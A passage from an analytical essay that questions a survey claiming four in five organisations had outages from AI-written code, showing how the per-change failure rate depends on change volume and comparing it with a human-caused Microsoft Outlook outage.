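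Surveys of companies have a similar problem. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages as a result of AI code. That share depends heavily on how many changes each organisation makes. If each makes *n* changes, and each change has the same independent chance *p* of causing an outage, then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.8, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.2^(1/*n*)

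*p* is about 1 in 63 with 100 changes per organisation, and about 1 in 6,200 with 10,000. The same headline figure could therefore come from a dangerous practice or a fairly reliable one.

A fair comparison would also need the failure rate of code that people write and review, because that code also causes outages. In November 2026, Microsoft's Outlook email service was down for most of a day, and Microsoft said AI agents were not involved. Microsoft's initial report, as recounted in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), traced the outage to a faulty fix released in July. Woodruff believes that people had written, reviewed and tested the software in the traditional way, yet the bug was in production for more than three months.
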